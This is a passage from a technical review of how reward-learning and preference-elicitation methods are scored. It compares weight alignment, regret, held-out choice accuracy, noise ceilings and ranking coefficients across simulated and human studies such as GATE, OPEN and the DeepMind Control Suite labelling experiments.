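An earlier driving test found much better transfer. Wilde, Kulić and Smith made 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users, scored them in one traffic scene, and checked them in five others where the second car started from a different position. Path error, a form of relative regret, had a correlation of 0.92 between training and test scenes, while weight error had a correlation of only 0.28 with the test result. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. The later study used only positive weights and computed correlations separately for each user and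 task, which may explain part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.48.

Neither score predicted anything in a third problem from 2020, where a robot had to learn which of 18 areas to use or avoid. A trip between two points passes through only some of the areas, so good behaviour on that trip gives little information about the rest.

### The choice of score can change the winner

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's correlation study used random estimates and ran no elicitation method, so it does not show whether the choice of score changes the ranking of actual methods. A score that is unreliable for one user may still rank two methods correctly when averaged over hundreds of users. Studies that ran competing methods and computed both scores give more direct evidence.

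The 2020 paper compared two rules for choosing questions. Information gain, the common rule, selects questions that remove as much uncertainty about the weights as possible. Maximum regret shows the user the best paths for two plausible weight vectors, chosen so that each path would be bad for a user with the other weights. In the basic driving problem, information gain had the lower weight error after ten questions, but the two rules produced about equally good paths. In the problem with 18 areas, the rules were equally poor at recovering the weights, but maximum regret found the user's best path in nearly every run after five questions, while information gain still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight.

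In their 2021 slider simulation, Wilde and colleagues also scored both rules both ways, with randomly chosen questions as a baseline:

| Rule | Alignment, 5 questions | Relative reward, 5 questions | Alignment, 20 questions | Relative reward, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

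After five questions, the order of the top two methods depends on which score is used. After 20, maximum regret scores slightly worse than random questions on alignment, even though the robot trained with maximum regret earns almost all the available reward.

Each rule tends to do well on the score that resembles its own goal. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) designed a method around this tendency in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The experimenter chooses any measure of similarity between two reward functions, and the method asks the question that should make the remaining plausible rewards most similar by that measure. It therefore doesn't use questions to resolve differences that the measure ignores.

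The researchers tested two versions in a synthetic problem with 15 features and 50 true weight vectors. One was built to predict the respondent's choices, and the other to match how strongly the true reward favours each trajectory in a set. Each version did better than the other on the score it was built for, and both beat information gain on both scores. But when the researchers learned standards of writing quality from one Reddit forum and applied them to another, the version built to predict choices did better on both.

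### Better tests with a known reward

Wilde and Alonso-Mora mainly suggest computing regret in several test tasks, as is common elsewhere in machine learning. Averaging over many tasks can also make the two kinds of score agree more closely. If the feature differences between two articles were equally likely to point in any direction, average regret would be exactly proportional to 1 − alignment, and B would lose nearly twice as much as A. Alignment is therefore a reasonable summary for someone who doesn't know which choices the estimate will be used to make. But in real tasks some directions are more likely than others, and a planner picks from many options at once.

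Testing learned rewards on separate tasks reveals little if almost any estimate can solve those tasks. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) introduced CRED, a method that designs new environments to ask about, and tested the learned rewards in environments not used for the questions. On street-map routes, CRED reduced the reward error by 97% compared with the best rival, but the resulting policy's accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The policy was already about 90% accurate before the first question because the reward strongly favoured reaching the destination.

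Wilde and Alonso-Mora propose searching adversarially for hard test tasks, which could bound the error in any task and so soften their second theorem. This search is easy for A and B if features range from 0 to 1. A is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it may pick the second and lose 2. B is indifferent between (⅓, 1) and (0, 0), so it may also pick the second and lose 2. The two estimates therefore have equal worst-case regret, which is a third result for the same pair.

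Skalse and colleagues bound worst-case regret using a distance called STARC. Their bound is consistent with the first theorem because it limits regret only as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and experimenters have to recompute the distance for each new environment in which they want the guarantee.

Some researchers score the whole learned reward because they want to use it for more than finding the single best action. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) acknowledges the criticism of alignment but still uses it as a score, and adds another for how well the learned reward predicts further choices. It leaves out regret because its subject is "reward learning, not reward optimization". This reason is sound if the reward will be used to predict people's behaviour or compare mediocre options, but it does not support a claim that the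 robot will behave well.

In the long tasks of *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), training any policy takes a lot of compute and finding the best one is infeasible. The paper therefore measures how far the learned and true rewards agree in ranking a varied set of trajectories. This comparison covers the bad trajectories as well as the best one, though the result depends on which trajectories are in the set.

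Reporting both classes of score takes little extra computation in a simulation with a fast planner. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) reports alignment for the weights and regret for the chosen trajectory. The case for a method is stronger if it leads on both scores than on only one, but if the scores disagree, the experimenter still has to decide what the reward will be used for.

It is unknown how much of the published research these problems affect. Wilde and Alonso-Mora did not study how often they occur in other papers or determine which kinds of features make the scores less reliable, and they used fairly simple planning problems. They suggest that researchers might redesign features, or adjust an estimate after learning so that it keeps its reward in training while doing as well as possible in the worst test task.

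### Comparing papers that use different scores

Two recent simulation studies use different measures, which matters when comparing their results. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) measures the straight-line distance between the learned and true weights, after scaling both to length 1. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* reports average relative regret over sequences of explanations.

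A distance of 0.2 on the first scale corresponds to an alignment of 0.98. Both estimates in the path-planning example had that alignment, but regret ranged from 0 to 0.52. No formula can therefore convert an error in the heart-transplant study into a regret comparable with the logic-puzzle results, and a smaller number in one paper is no evidence that its method is better.

The score also affects comparisons within each paper. The heart-transplant study used its simulations to choose a method for questioning real stakeholders. Its hybrid method needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret rule that the researchers had adapted to aim for accurate weights. The hybrid is therefore the better of the two for recovering weights, but the comparison doesn't show which would lead to better decisions sooner. The results from 2020 and 2021 suggest that the ranking could differ.

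In the logic-puzzle study, alignment would not reveal some errors that matter, because the true weights are so uneven that the largest can dominate the score. With true weights (100, 1), an estimate of (100, −1) has an alignment of 0.9998, yet it leads to the wrong choice whenever two options tie on the first feature and differ on the second. Regret reveals this error if the test puzzles include such ties.

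Even two papers on the same method can be hard to compare. The 2025 paper on CRED scores behaviour in test environments, while *CRED*, from 2026, reports the correlation between true and estimated rewards. Researchers could make such results comparable by publishing the true and learned weights from every run. Anyone with the same set of options could then compute either score, which isn't possible from a published regret because readers can't recover the weights from it.

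## The case for human studies: scores used when the reward is unknown

Researchers who test methods on people's own preferences can't use scores that require knowing the true reward. They accept this limitation because elicitation methods are meant for people, who can be much harder to question than a program.

A formula-based respondent usually uses the same features and response model as the method being tested, so a good recovery score cannot show whether people attend to those features, add them up, or make the errors that the model allows.

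Simulated respondents also understand every question. In OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), Handa and colleagues' method, each question starts as a pair of feature lists, which GPT-4 rewrites in plain words. For 39 participants, the researchers skipped the rewriting and showed the raw lists with a key to the features. These people became significantly worse at conveying their preferences, and one wrote of being "thoroughly confused". A simulation replaces the person with a formula that takes feature lists as input, so the rewriting would have made no difference there.

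People also run out of patience, while a simulated user will answer any number of questions. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) tests methods that help someone choose a car from a dataset with 57 attributes. One rival method needed more than 1,000 questions, so the researchers left it out of their human study.

Many researchers still don't test their methods on people. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that only 22 had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors. (Their list counts one 2023 paper in both groups, which barely changes the share.) Of those 22 papers, 41% included non-experts, and none adequately described its participants' gender, ethnicity and education. Eighteen reported the number of participants, with a median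 of 19 and a range from 4 to 143. The survey left out work on large language models, so it doesn't show how often researchers test methods like OPEN on people.

Muslimani and Taylor accept that simulated respondents are efficient and controlled, but they consider human feedback essential, partly because nobody knows whether current algorithms work equally well for different groups of people. They ran a study with 16 people but scored the resulting agents with the task's built-in reward.

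### Predicting further choices

Held-out choice accuracy is the share of a person's choices that the learned reward predicts, counting only choices that were not used for learning. Experimenters can compute it for methods that return weights, a neural network or a transcript. But people are not perfectly consistent, so even a person's true reward would fail to predict some of their choices. The noise ceiling is the highest expected accuracy that any predictor can achieve.

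Suppose the news reader with true weights (3, 1) answers by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, and the test has three pairs. The table gives the chance that the true weights and the two earlier estimates, A = (1, 1) and B = (3, −1), each predict the reader's choice.

| Test pair | True reward gap | True weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| (0, 1) or (0, 0) | 1 | 73% | 73% | 27% |
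| (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 4 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Average | | 78% | 70% | 62% |

The noise ceiling is 78%, so even a method that recovered the weights perfectly would mispredict 22% of choices. The last pair cannot distinguish between the three estimates, which would all score 98% on a test made up of such pairs.

It takes many answers to detect the 8-point gap between the true weights and A. Suppose one method always recovers the true weights, another always returns A, and separate groups of participants test them. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, each method needs about

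n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two expected accuracies. With p₁ = 0.7785 and p₂ = 0.6969, n is about 450.

This calculation assumes that all the answers are independent. If each person answers 15 pairs, 450 answers take 30 people. But one person's answers tend to be correlated, because a method that is wrong about someone's preferences will mispredict many of their choices. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person raises the number of people needed per method by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, from 30 to about 72.

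An experimenter needs fewer answers if both methods question the same people and both estimates are scored on the same choices. The true weights and A then differ only on the first pair, and about 385 answers in total are enough instead of 900, again assuming independence. But the first method's questions may affect how people answer the second method's questions.

### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy ignores how confident a prediction is. The log-likelihood takes confidence into account by using the probability that the learned reward gave to each answer. Researchers often report it as an average loss, where lower is better:

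loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(the answer the person gave)

On the three test pairs, the expected loss is 0.45 for the true weights, 0.51 for A and 0.74 for B. A coin toss, which gives every answer a probability of one half, has a loss of 0.69. B is more accurate than the coin toss but has a worse log-likelihood, because it assigns high probabilities to choices it often gets wrong. For example, it gives the reader a 92% chance of picking (1, 0) over (0.5, 1), when the real chance is 62%.

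The loss depends on the scale of the weights, but a person's choices determine only the product of that scale and β. Shrinking all of B's weights by the same factor would lower its loss by making its predictions less confident, without changing which option it ranks higher in any pair. A method with a poor log-likelihood may therefore have a good estimate of what the person likes but a wrong estimate of how consistently they choose it.

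### Finding the ceiling for real people

Nobody knows a participant's β or true reward, so researchers estimate the noise ceiling from answers. One approach uses other people's answers. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten people judged the same pairs of sentences. The researchers predicted each person's choices from the majority vote of the other nine to get a lower estimate of the ceiling, and included the person's own vote to get an upper estimate. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses a similar procedure with average rankings, because its models make the same predictions for everyone and the participants disagree.

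A ceiling based on other people's answers is too low for methods that learn individual tastes. If half the readers love science and half avoid it, a majority vote does no better than a coin toss, but a good elicitation method could predict nearly every choice. To set a ceiling for such a method, the experimenter needs to ask the same person the same question again.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session with the layout shuffled. For each pair, the researchers measured how often each participant gave their usual answer, meaning the one they gave more often overall. This is also the accuracy of always predicting that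 person's usual answer. It averaged 99% or more on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86–88% on the three controversial ones. These figures slightly overstate the highest accuracy a method could reach, because the same answers were used to determine what was usual. A method with 86% accuracy on the controversial pairs may therefore have almost no room to improve.

### GATE: 388 people and three subjects

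Li and colleagues coined the name GATE (generative active task elicitation) for methods in which a language model writes its own questions. They preregistered their human study and recruited 388 people, most of them through the online platform Prolific. The participants answered questions about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings look like valid email addresses. After five minutes, they judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 estimated from the transcript how likely each participant was to say yes to each case.

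The score is based on p(correct), the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. If GPT-4 estimated a 0.8 probability of yes, p(correct) is 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers computed how much p(correct) had risen after each minute of questioning and took the area under that curve, so earlier gains count for more. A method that gains 10 points after one minute and then stops improving has an area of 4 × 10 = 40 point-minutes. A method that gains nothing for three minutes and then gains 15 points has an area of 2 × 15 = 30, although its final predictions are better.

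| Method | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label random articles | 30, articles only | Significantly worse than the GATE methods |
| Label articles from varied clusters | 31, articles only | Significantly worse than the GATE methods |
| Write a description of one's preferences | 86 | Slightly worse than asking nothing in the email task |
| GATE, invented examples to judge | 80 | Significantly better than asking nothing in all three tasks |
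| GATE, yes-or-no questions | 80 | Better than written descriptions in all three tasks |
| GATE, open questions | 81 | Largest advantage over labelling articles |

Yes-or-no and open questions also did better than asking nothing in every task, but the improvement was not significant in the email task, with 19 people each. The advantage of yes-or-no questions over written descriptions was not significant for the bread question either. Li and colleagues did not have the budget for larger groups.

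Averaging p(correct) favours overconfident predictions, a flaw that log-likelihood avoids. Suppose someone says yes to a certain kind of article 60% of the time. A model that predicts 0.6 will have an average p(correct) of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that predicts 1 will average 0.6. When Li and colleagues switched to a score that depends only on whether accepted cases got higher probabilities than rejected ones, the general pattern held, but the gains were smaller and more variable.

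### OPEN: six combinations of questioner and predictor

After each answer, Handa and colleagues measured how far accuracy on their 15 pairs of news articles had risen above its starting level, then summed these gains. Their six groups separate the effect of how questions were chosen from the effect of how answers were predicted. The predictions came from either OPEN's weighted sum of features or GPT-4 reading the conversation.

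| Questions | Predictor | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN's comparisons | OPEN | 44 | Highest gain |
| GPT-4's comparisons | OPEN | 48 | Lower than with OPEN's comparisons |
| OPEN's comparisons as raw feature lists | OPEN | 39 | Significantly lower |
| OPEN's comparisons | GPT-4 | 44 | Lower than with OPEN's predictor |
| GPT-4's comparisons | GPT-4 | 41 | Far below GPT-4's open questions |
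| GPT-4's open questions | GPT-4 | 39 | Best result with GPT-4 as predictor |

Held-out accuracy measures the questions and the predictor together, so which questions look best depends on the predictor. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open questions did far better than OPEN's comparisons. OPEN's comparisons did best only with OPEN's predictor, which cannot use free-text answers. GPT-4 also made all the predictions in GATE, so people who labelled articles may have revealed more about themselves than it could use. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model could well make better use of labels and comparisons, so neither ranking necessarily holds for methods built today.

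Each condition had 39 to 48 people and produced 585 to 720 test answers. That is enough to detect the 8-point gap from the earlier example if the answers are independent. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, detecting it would take almost 1,100 answers per condition. Everyone also saw the same 30 articles. A different 30 might favour a different method, and recruiting more people would not solve this problem.

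### Ratings and direct comparisons

An experimenter can also show people what the method produced and ask how much they like it, instead of predicting their choices. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) studies a system that matches a person with one language model out of many by asking them to compare replies. Participants used it side by side with a rival system and rated the final model each system picked for them on two 5-point scales. The study labelled the systems "System A" and "System B", which keeps people from favouring the researchers' own. The 41 people in the text study and 10 in the image study were volunteers from the researchers' networks, and about 90% of the sample had a degree.

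A rating covers everything the person cares about, including features that nobody listed. But people can only rate what they see. If a robot takes a decent path when a much better one was available, the participant may rate it 4 out of 5 and never learn about the better one. Regret measures how much reward was lost by not taking the best path, but calculating it requires knowing the true reward.

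Ratings of the questions' thoroughness are even less reliable. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who had written a description of their article preferences rated its coverage of those preferences 5.3 out of 7 on average. After they had seen the test cases, the average fell to 3.9. In the study by Handa and colleagues, participants felt that GPT-4's comparisons had covered their preferences well, but changed their minds during the test. The predictions were no more accurate than with other methods.

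Asking people to choose between two methods' results avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, 18 of 30 participants preferred the cars that the new method recommended, 8 preferred the rival's, and 4 found them comparable. A sign test that excludes the four ties gives p = 0.08, so the lead could be due to chance. The count also doesn't indicate how large the difference was, or whether either list contained a car that the person would buy.

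When people judge personalised replies, it matters whose preferences the replies were tailored to. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports that participants preferred a personalised reply to a non-personalised one in 62% of comparisons. However, the researchers had tailored the personalised replies to synthetic personas that the participants knew nothing about. The result suggests that tailoring makes replies seem more fitting in general, but it is not evidence that the method learned what these participants wanted.

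### Ease and mental effort

Simulated respondents don't find questions tiring, so only a human study can measure effort. Researchers usually take the wording of their effort questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding and frustrating a task was. In the user study for *CRED*, 25 people rated the workload of its questions at a median of 1.83, compared with 2.67 and 2.33 for questions chosen in two other ways. Participants in the GATE study generally found yes-or-no questions and labelling less demanding than writing a description, while OPEN's participants reported about the same effort for every method.

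Li and colleagues define the best method as the one that minimises a weighted sum of user effort and the mismatch between predicted and real choices. On this view, a method that predicts slightly worse but takes half the effort may be better. Effort alone is a poor guide, since repeatedly asking someone the same easy question would score well. Effort can also affect how reliable the answers are. The pilot by Basu and colleagues suggests that people answered more consistently when the options differed in few features.

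### Agreement between rankings

Some researchers want to know whether a learned reward ranks whole courses of behaviour the way a person does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the experimenter checks which trajectory in each pair has the higher return under the learned reward. The score is

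coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number that only the reward ties, and Y the number that only the person ties. It runs from −1 to 1. Doubling the reward leaves it unchanged, and so does potential shaping, provided the trajectories start from the same states.

If the news reader picked the better option in all three test pairs, A would get two pairs right and one wrong, for a coefficient of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. B would miss a different pair and get the same score. A tie lowers the coefficient less than an error does. If the first pair were instead a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which A values equally, A's coefficient would be 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it has a noise ceiling too. For the reader with β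 = 1, even the true weights would average only about 0.56.

There is some evidence that raising the coefficient improves behaviour. In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The six who saw the coefficient as they worked produced rewards whose agents landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not. Those six also reported about 30% less mental workload. The groups were small, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, and the participants were trying to match the preferences of one of the researchers.

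The coefficient can be perfect for a flawed reward if the pairs are too easy. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, compared trajectories from a fully trained agent with trajectories from a half-trained one. They then scored several rewards in a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door:

| Reward | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | PPAC |
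|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Same reward everywhere | −1.00 | −0.94 |

The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) is their alternative. It starts with a policy that imitates the rejected trajectories and improves it step by step towards the behaviour in the preferred ones, which produces a chain of policies from worst to best. The experimenter then ranks the policies by how much learned reward each one collects and measures how well that ranking matches the order of the chain. The intermediate policies expose errors that a comparison of good with mediocre behaviour misses.

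The chain is in the right order only if the preferred trajectories come from a single expert who acts optimally under the true reward. This condition held for the trained agents in this experiment, which involved no people, but it is doubtful in an elicitation study, where the preferred clip is often just the less bad of two. Wang and colleagues also warn that a high PPAC is evidence for a reward only in the situations that the trajectories cover.

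### When a learned reward has to produce text

Most proxy scores test a learned reward on options that already exist. Predicting choices well may not be enough if the reward is supposed to guide a system that writes something new. Rezk, Pan and colleagues tested this in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (December 2025), using language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the system adds the model's score for each likely token to a multiple of the user's learned reward and picks the token with the highest total.

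They first checked whether rewards that predict a user's preferences accurately also make this combined score higher for the texts the user preferred, and found only a weak link. Across methods for learning personal rewards, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation) was between 0.08 and 0.31 on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on a set of conversations with people from many countries. Still, one method, LoRE, did well on both measures for the summaries, with 83% and 81%.

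Ranking existing texts and writing a good one are different tasks. To test writing, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark of research abstracts and their original titles. The system writes a title in the style of a particular researcher, and the score is its word overlap with the real one. The correlation between the reward's accuracy and the quality of the text was slightly negative, from −0.15 to −0.11. With the largest model, rewards that differed by about 20 points in accuracy produced titles with nearly identical overlap, around 46 out of 100. Just showing the model similar examples of the user's titles produced a higher overlap, 48.9.

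Scoring text with the same learned reward that guided it was misleading. One reward model scored the text it had guided higher than unguided text in almost every case, even though the guided text overlapped slightly less with the real titles.

Pref-LaMP also has limits as a test of taste. In each pair, the preferred title is the abstract's own and the rejected one comes from a similar paper by someone else. A reward model can therefore score well by checking which title fits the topic, which may explain why a reward shared by all users reached 85% accuracy and most personal rewards scored lower. A researcher might also be happy with a title that shares few words with the one they chose. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Even so, the finding is a reason to judge the generated text itself when a learned reward will be used to produce it.

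### Whether people have a reward to recover

These scores substitute for a comparison with the true reward, and some researchers doubt that people have a true reward. In the study by Li and colleagues, some participants broke their own rules about email addresses. They may have had a fixed reward and described it badly, or they may have worked out what they thought only when they saw the examples.

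Since the 1970s, psychologists including Paul Slovic have argued that people construct preferences in response to the question they are asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had people consider two bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had a stable reward, the bet they valued more should not depend on how the experimenter asked. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) applies this argument to elicitation methods, citing evidence that people in unfamiliar situations develop preferences while making decisions.

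But noise can produce similar reversals. Suppose someone with a stable preference for the safer bet picks it 90% of the time in direct choices, but prices it higher only 60% of the time because setting prices is harder. A group of such people would seem to prefer the safer bet more strongly when choosing than when pricing. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations of results stable preferences can produce, given noise and differences between people. They found that 80–90% of the results from 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers were consistent with stable preferences.

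This test is lenient, as the researchers acknowledge. They also ran a test that used the same individuals' choices and prices and assumed normally distributed preferences and noise. It rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The deviations had no consistent direction, so people were not simply more cautious when choosing. A rejection could also mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong.

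The kidney study supports the same conclusion. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a decision model to each of a person's sessions and found that the models made significantly different predictions. Random mistakes around a fixed reward would not easily explain these differences, and the researchers suggest that people may change how they decide between sessions.

If how people are asked affects their preferences, held-out choices may favour methods whose questions resemble the test. OPEN used comparisons to elicit preferences and was also tested on comparisons. But this resemblance cannot fully explain performance, because open questions did better than comparisons on the same test when GPT-4 made the predictions.

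A different objection holds even for people whose preferences never change. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what someone wants from how rationally they pursue it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, a reader with weights (3, 1) and β = 1 has the same answer probabilities as a reader with weights (−3, −1) and β = −1, who hates science and local news and tends to pick whatever they like less. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because absurd explanations can be as simple as the sensible one. Researchers therefore have to assume something about rationality, such as that β is positive. In a simulation, that assumption is true because the experimenter built it into the simulated user.

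Predicting choices is a reasonable aim for a system that only needs to guess which article someone will click on, but it works less well for a system that acts on the reward. Li and colleagues define success as agreement with the choices the person would have made. This definition treats the two readers as the same, since every correct prediction about one is also correct for the other. But a system told to maximise the reward would give one reader as much science as possible and the other none, so it needs the assumption about rationality, which cannot be inferred from their choices.

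## The compromise: giving people an assigned reward

Experimenters who tell participants what to prefer get human answers and still have a known reward to score them against. Economists developed the same idea decades earlier. To check whether a market reaches the price that theory predicts, they need to know how much each buyer values the goods. Vernon Smith used money to create those values, a method he called induced value theory in a 1976 paper. The experimenter tells a buyer that a token is worth $3 and pays them the difference between $3 and the price they agree with a seller, so a buyer who gets the token for $2 earns $1. Buyers who prefer more money to less then have a reason to act as if the token were worth $3. Smith recognised that this can fail if people also care about other things, such as the effort of trading or how much other participants earn.

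Researchers who test elicitation methods often don't pay participants for acting on the assigned reward. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, paid participants $16 an hour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), paid a fixed $7.50 for completing one of their experiments. Without the incentive, the experimenter has to rely on participants to understand the instructions and be willing to follow them.

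### Numbers, words and examples

Peng and colleagues gave participants the exact weights to answer by. Instructions in words are usually less precise. In *CRED*, participants heard that the robot could cross grass but that such routes might use more energy. This tells people to avoid grass, but not how long a detour is worth taking. The linear reward used for scoring fixes that trade-off, so a participant could follow the instructions and still give answers that count as wrong. The vagueness seems to have done little harm in the study's tabletop task, where the rewards that CRED learned from six queries had a median correlation of 0.97 with the assigned reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two rival methods.

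Examples can convey trade-offs that are hard to put into words. Merker and colleagues showed participants three robot movements chosen under the true reward before asking ten queries in each of two tasks. But participants have to work out a reward from a few examples, which is much like the problem the method is meant to solve.

### Answers worked out from a list of weights

Peng and colleagues studied a method in which people say which of two mushrooms is better and which features mattered. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour and smell, each with three possible values. If someone mentions only colour, the method treats the other five features as irrelevant to that choice. It then makes new training examples by swapping those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same answer. If the mushrooms differ on all five, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or not swap them, so one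 answer can become 32 training examples.

The researchers first tested the method on a program that answered perfectly, and then recruited 36 people. They taught participants to calculate how tasty a mushroom was from a list of weights. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions. Twelve people only compared mushrooms, 12 also compared them feature by feature, and 12 did both and described the important features in words. The score was the probability that the learned reward gave to the truly best mushroom. As in the simulation, the method with descriptions did best, especially when few features affected the reward.

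People's mistakes therefore didn't cancel out the method's advantage, but the task made the additional question unusually easy. When only one weight on the list differs from zero, a participant can see which feature matters without knowing their own tastes. Participants in the study by Handa and colleagues had no such list, and their rankings of features by importance predicted their choices poorly. An assigned reward gives similar help to any method that asks open questions, because participants can repeat their instructions when asked what matters to them.

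The study also measured effort. People who compared every feature as well as mushrooms found it harder to describe their preferences, felt more frustrated and took longer than people who only compared mushrooms. The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase on these measures, even though it had more to do. Each group had only 12 people, so this result may be due to chance differences between the groups.

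### Three tasks for a simulated walker

In robot studies, the assigned reward is usually a task described in words. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used three tasks, in which a simulated two-legged figure had to stand, walk or run. They gave people a description of success in one of the tasks, showed them two clips and asked which was the better example. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became its label. The study collected about 280,000 judgements from 2,033 people in 46 countries.

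For each task, the researchers trained some agents on these human labels and others on synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher task reward, like the Oracle teacher in B-Pref. Every agent learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, 100 in each of ten rounds. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued until step 500,000. The researchers then computed normalised returns with the task reward that had generated the synthetic labels.

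| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0–190,000 | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000–500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000–500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

While the feedback continued, the two kinds of label worked about equally well on average. After the last round, the agents trained on synthetic labels did better in all three tasks, with the largest gap in standing. The agents trained on human labels didn't get worse on average, but those in the standing task hardly improved.

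Human labels had an advantage at the start. Before the first round, the agents had no information about the task, so the researchers could give people and the program the same pairs of near-random movements. They then trained agents for 20,000 steps on the resulting labels. The normalised returns with human and synthetic labels, respectively, were 0.66 and 0.54 for standing, 0.87 and 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 for running.

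Strangely, labels taken directly from the scoring formula led to lower scores. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties may be the reason. People often judged two flailing figures to be equally good, but the program never did. When one clip is labeled the winner, training pushes the two clips' predicted rewards apart, even if the winner's true reward was only slightly higher. A tie pulls them together, which is closer to the truth when the clips are about equally bad.

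### What the late gap shows

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the late gap to human judgement. They argue that once the figure is close to doing the task properly, people can't guide it as well as the program can.

People's agreement with each other, however, rose from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had been guessing, they should have disagreed more as training went on. Late in training, they agreed most about standing, the task with the largest gap. Over the whole of training, standing was also where the majority's labels matched the program's least often. People may therefore have shared an idea of the task that differed from the formula.

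The formula for standing differs from the everyday meaning of the word. The three tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite. In its published code, three quarters of the standing reward depends on the height of the torso and the rest on how upright it is. The reward doesn't depend on the position of the feet or on keeping still, though a person may well care about both.

The evidence for walking is harder to interpret. An agent trained on human labels to walk ended up running, with both feet off the ground at once. This suggests that people had an unusual idea of walking, but it doesn't explain why the agent lost reward, because the formula gives the full reward for speed at anything above or equal to one metre per second. The agent must have lost reward for something else, such as leaning too far or moving too slowly some of the time. The majority's labels also matched the program's less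 often in the last two rounds of the walking task, which would happen whether people were judging badly or applying a different standard.

Alternatively, people may not have seen the differences that the program used. The program can rank two clips whose rewards differ by a tiny amount, while a person may see two equally good walks. In the last round, ties were still about as common as clear preferences for walking and running. If this explains the lost reward, the robot's owner might not notice the loss either.

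Metcalf and colleagues also tried to improve the first-round labels by using only the 100 pairs on which people agreed most. This gave lower normalised returns than picking 100 pairs at random, at 0.55 against 0.66 for standing and 0.56 against 0.87 for walking. Pairs that everyone agrees on may be so easy that the reward model learns little from them.

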